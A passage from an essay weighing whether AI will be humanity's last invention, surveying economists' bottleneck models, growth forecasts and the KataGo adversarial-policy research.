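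The parameter θ determines how output at different tasks combines into progress. If θ were 1, progress would depend on the ordinary average, and a huge gain at one task could make up for slowness at another. When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean, which stays close to the weakest values. Suppose two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1. If one output becomes infinite, the ordinary average also becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2.

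Now suppose θ is −1 and machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, which is roughly the non-labour share in rich countries. AI takes on half of the tasks that people do, and machines become infinitely productive at everything they do. The remaining human tasks used to take up a third of the budget. In the model they also accounted for a third of the delay, so removing all the other delays makes progress three times as fast. The whole budget can now go to the remaining tasks, which triples the work done on them and speeds up progress by another factor of three, for a ninefold gain in total.

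In general, if people keep a fraction h of their former tasks and machines started with a share s of spending, the most that AI can multiply the rate of progress by is:

1 / (h × (1 − s))²

For other negative values of θ, the exponent is (θ − 1)/θ instead of 2.

The formula assumes that every machine becomes infinitely productive, including microscopes and particle accelerators. Jones also considers a case in which AI can improve only half of the machine tasks and the rest need equipment that doesn't improve. The last column of the table applies his reasoning to each level of automation.

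| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up | Maximum if half the machine tasks need equipment that does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | No limit | 36 times |

In the middle column, the limit disappears only when no human task remains, which is what Good assumed. In the last column, machines would then be doing all the inventing, as the last-invention claim requires, but research would still be at most 36 times as fast because it would depend on ordinary equipment.

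The model explains much of the contrast between the two fields. Jones expects superintelligence to bring enormous gains in pure mathematics, where nearly every task consists of thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development. Medicine could gain even less than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that money saved on some tasks can speed up the others. Extra money can pay for more trial sites, but it can't shorten a year of follow-up. If the savings could not speed up the remaining human tasks at all, the limits in the middle column for 25%, 50% and 90% automation would fall to 2, 3 and 15.

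The results also depend heavily on θ. If it were −0.5, the three limits in the table would be 8, 27 and 3,375. The value of −1 comes from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who looked at how the output of research teams varied with their members. They found θ below zero in every one of hundreds of fields and about −1 in the typical field. But they compared people with other people, and people's abilities differ far less from one another's than from an infinitely productive machine's.

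Jones gives some evidence that similar bottlenecks limit machines. In a minute, a computer can do a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed one important task in drug design but did not greatly speed up the whole process.

A more serious limitation is that the calculations assume a fixed list of tasks. Computers and AlphaFold made existing tasks faster, whereas Amodei expects AI to find methods that make some tasks unnecessary. If AI could predict a drug's effects well enough, doctors would no longer need long trials, the slowest task in medicine. But before trusting its predictions, they would have to check many of them against the results of real trials.

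## Factories, firms and economies: what stands between an idea and its use

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies technology and work, thinks people will stay necessary because of everything that has to happen after somebody has a good idea. He argued against the last-invention claim in a March 2026 essay, published by Arab News as *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* Frey grants for the sake of argument that future AI will find new solutions far beyond the reach of today's systems, so his objections mainly concern the third condition, that human contributions no longer add anything needed.

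### The weakest step

Frey compares invention to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in the cold. AI, he argues, might greatly speed up early medical research without improving anyone's life if it can't also get drugs through clinical trials, approval and large-scale manufacturing. People would then move to whichever steps were slowing the process.

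This stretches the word "invention" further than Good did. An official who approves a drug is not inventing it. Manufacturing is a better example, because finding a way to make something cheaply in large numbers often requires further invention. But Frey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any cognitive task, and designing a production line and planning a trial are both cognitive tasks.

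Frey leaves out another weak link in the Challenger disaster. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters had recommended against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Extra intelligence does little for an organisation that ignores what its own engineers know. Failures like this can ruin an invention, but they already happened when all the inventors were human.

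People might lose work to AI before it does every step of production better than they do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and lets firms hand several neighbouring steps to AI as a block. The usual rule that everyone should do what they are comparatively best at can fail in this model because, to avoid interrupting the block, a firm might let AI do a middle step that suits a person better.

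### People with AI against AI alone

Frey also argues that AI would have to outperform people who use AI, not just people without it. This is the right test for the third condition, and it is harder than the one Good set. Frey expects AI to fail it because people and machines have different blind spots, and so will continue to do better together than either does alone.

Experiments so far only partly support him. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. The fact that people and AI make different mistakes helps a team only if the people can tell when to overrule the AI.

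Frey's own evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Frey writes that in 2023 researchers showed an amateur could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it played so oddly that amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect in time. Human experts could learn the method and use it against several top programs without a computer's help.

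The weakness was hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training KataGo on examples of the trick, training it for nine rounds against new attackers, and building a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks they were designed for, but none withstood newly trained attackers. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender won 81% of its games against it at one superhuman setting. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the same ring, which people find easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need a significantly different design.

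Frey is right that a machine can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. But a program found this mistake, and people learned it from the program. In research, one AI system might also catch another's errors without a person's help. The Go results give some reason to doubt this, because the same trick worked on programs built by different teams, and even on a different type of network. AI systems that learn in similar ways may share blind spots, though the AI that exposed the ring had a different goal.

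A machine with a weakness like KataGo's would not meet Good's definition. In a January 2026 interview published by the World Economic Forum as *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity*, Frey concluded from the Go case that AI needs to cope better with unfamiliar situations, which will take more research. He did not say that people would have to do that research.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

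Henry Ford's Model T turned the car into a mass-market product. According to Frey, the way Ford organised production mattered more than the design. Delegations from Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and elsewhere visited his factories because the know-how they wanted was in the routines, the tools, the order of the work and the problems that workers solved every day, and no blueprint contained it. Toyota's lean production was hard to copy for the same reason. Frey adds that industries would not cluster in places such as Silicon Valley if knowledge travelled easily.

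He argues that the last-invention claim wrongly assumes people can write down everything relevant. But machines can also watch, as the delegations came to do. A photograph in Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) shows humanoid robots following technicians around a centre in Shaoxing, China, in September 2025 to learn their job skills. Neural networks also acquire a good deal of skill that nobody has put into words. KataGo, for example, learned to choose its Go moves mostly by playing against itself.

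The claim requires only that machines can acquire know-how in some way, which could include practice. Practice in a factory is much slower than practice at Go, because a robot can't assemble millions of cars overnight to see what goes wrong. Simulations would help only as far as they matched the real factory. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't settle whether humans or machines would make that progress.

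Frey anticipates the reply that companies could put cameras, microphones and sensors everywhere. He answers that workers might not share what they know with a system that records them, and that recording everything would conflict with European privacy law. He also doubts that a machine can capture all human know-how, let alone judgement.

The legal obstacle could keep people necessary for as long as the law stood, but because society had chosen to protect them from surveillance. It also matters only where AI has to learn from existing workers. An AI that designed a new kind of factory could work out the routines by running it, much as Ford's company did. Frey's doubt about judgement is more serious for Good's claim, because it concerns what machines can learn at all. But Frey gives no example of a skill that a person can learn by watching and practising and a machine can't.

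Frey argues that AI will not do all the inventing and that its inventions will not spread quickly. His evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

### Infinite software

Economists have tried to estimate how much weak links limit growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) asks what would happen if the United States had infinite software. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, and he calculates that Americans would be only about 2% richer, because they would soon run short of everything else.

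The calculation comes from a paper he wrote with a Stanford colleague, Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and that nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, the economy follows a fixed recipe, so extra eggs are useless without extra flour. At 1 or above, an infinite amount of one task would by itself make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main calculations, while the 2% answer comes from assuming 0.5.

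| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from infinite software (2% of the economy) | Gain from infinitely productive AI in place of half of all labour (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The right-hand column roughly represents automating all cognitive work. Its values vary so widely that the choice of σ matters more than anything else in the calculation.

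The formula also assumes that all other workers and machines stay where they are. Benjamin Jones's model of research lets people spend the money that AI saves on the remaining tasks. If resources could move as freely here, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). Infinite software would then be worth about 4%, and the 19% in the table would become about 78%. Real gains would probably fall between the two sets of figures, because an accountant who loses a job needs time to retrain as an electrician.

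A larger problem is that the example covers only what software does now. Software good enough to run a robot or design a factory would take over tasks outside its present 2%, as believers in ultraintelligence expect. Some limits would remain even then. The economist Timothy Taylor points out in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

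Charles Jones uses the example to argue that AI's effects could be delayed, and does not treat it as a forecast. He considers it quite possible that machines will eventually do every task a person can do, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### How long the weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much American growth since 1950 came from machines taking over tasks from people. They divided industries into tasks that either people or machines can do. Nobody keeps records of this shift, so in a step they call "heroic", they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one by a given year.

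They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. But the measurement depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks. For private business as a whole, machines are estimated to have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people, but that figure would fall to 0.1 if machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported.

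The second half of the paper simulates future growth, with automation producing more ideas and ideas making more automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as the computer industry's have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones's slides of May 2026 raised the 2040 figure to 13%. In this faster case, unless people must keep doing some essential tasks, income becomes infinite before 2060, which in practice means the model stops applying.

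In the slower case, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth explodes in the first and eventually falls towards half a per cent a year in the second, but the two paths look the same for the next 75 years. Even after decades of ordinary growth, we would therefore have little evidence about whether machines will eventually do everything.

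The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to be automated last include teaching a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Almost none of this work is inventing, but it slows research in their model because ideas come from spending general economic output. A shortage of electricians and teachers therefore holds back research as much as the rest of the economy. A real laboratory might be automated much sooner than a kindergarten.

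Coey (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. New ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the worst bottlenecks. The model also can't represent AI that specifically improves AI, or digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is far easier than building them into a working model.

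The blogger at Bayesian Investor thinks Jones and Tonetti assume automation will come too slowly, partly because their data end between 2017 and 2023. He expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to be growing at least 30% a year by 2040. His main evidence is that AI has rapidly caught up with people on cognitive tests, and he assumes physical work will follow the same pattern. That is a large assumption, since robots wear out and somebody has to build them. But if he is right, human labour will no longer be the weak link, and σ will matter much less.

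Growth is also an imperfect measure of invention, because an economy could grow very fast by putting millions of robots to work making things that people had already invented. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises the argument of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect AI to add more to growth by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research.

### The low forecasts and the figures so far

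Some economists expected much less. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time by the likely savings on each task. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and got 0.7 points. Acemoglu's forecast does not test the last-invention claim, because he left out major scientific discoveries by AI, which he thought would come too late to matter in that decade.

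Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, running water and the car had transformed life in ways that later inventions could not match. He predicted that output per hour would grow by about 1.2% a year until 2040. He later bet the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that it would grow by an average of no more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s.

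In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is above Gordon's forecast but at the low end of the range for the past two years. One year's figure isn't enough to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects productivity. But it does show that AI can solve dozens of famous mathematical problems without a visible jump in productivity growth, as Charles Jones would expect.

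### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the term doesn't imply a small effect. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. Each has its own speed limit, and they expect the full effects on the economy to take decades.

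In a July lecture, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan illustrated this with factories. Owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The larger gains came once they had rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers. He also reported that over about two years, AI agents became far more capable but only five to ten percentage points more reliable. Like Frey, he counts tacit knowledge among the barriers, but he expects AI systems to acquire it gradually as people use them.

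Narayanan also thinks people who use AI can win a race against AI acting alone, because human performance is limited more by tools and learning than by biology. People keep that advantage only while they add something to what the AI does by itself. A better calculator makes an accountant more productive, but doing long division by hand as well wouldn't improve its answers. Narayanan's argument is partly about what people should allow, since he considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian even if the AI is well behaved.

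He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great human discoveries, except perhaps in a few narrow cases. Three months later, OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with the strange new code that had astonished Moshkovitz. His judgement now looks out of date, at least in mathematics.

By November the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They also report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced in their tests. They don't claim from this that people will always be needed, and they plan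 to repeat the tests as models improve. They are more definite about speed, but they don't treat the delays as fixed. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster.

### Regulators and other human bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen too accepts that AI will become very powerful, as he told researchers at Google DeepMind in July 2026 in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*. He doubts that AGI is a well-defined point, however, and sees a continuum instead. In a February 2025 blog post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he predicted that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Much of the economy consists of government, health care and education, which adopt new tools slowly and tend to take up a growing share of spending as other things become cheaper.

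Cowen argued that human bottlenecks become more important as AI gets better. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of official approval would limit the supply of new medicines. In this example, he accepts that AI would supply the ideas and denies only that the results would arrive quickly. Even half a percentage point of extra growth a year would make a very large difference over several decades.

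Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, was more doubtful about the inventing itself. In a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu in *Asterisk* magazine, he argued that explosive growth was unlikely because even a few tasks that AI could not do would hold back the rest. Some of those tasks might be part of research, such as slow experiments, but these would require human inventors only if AI couldn't design them or interpret the results.
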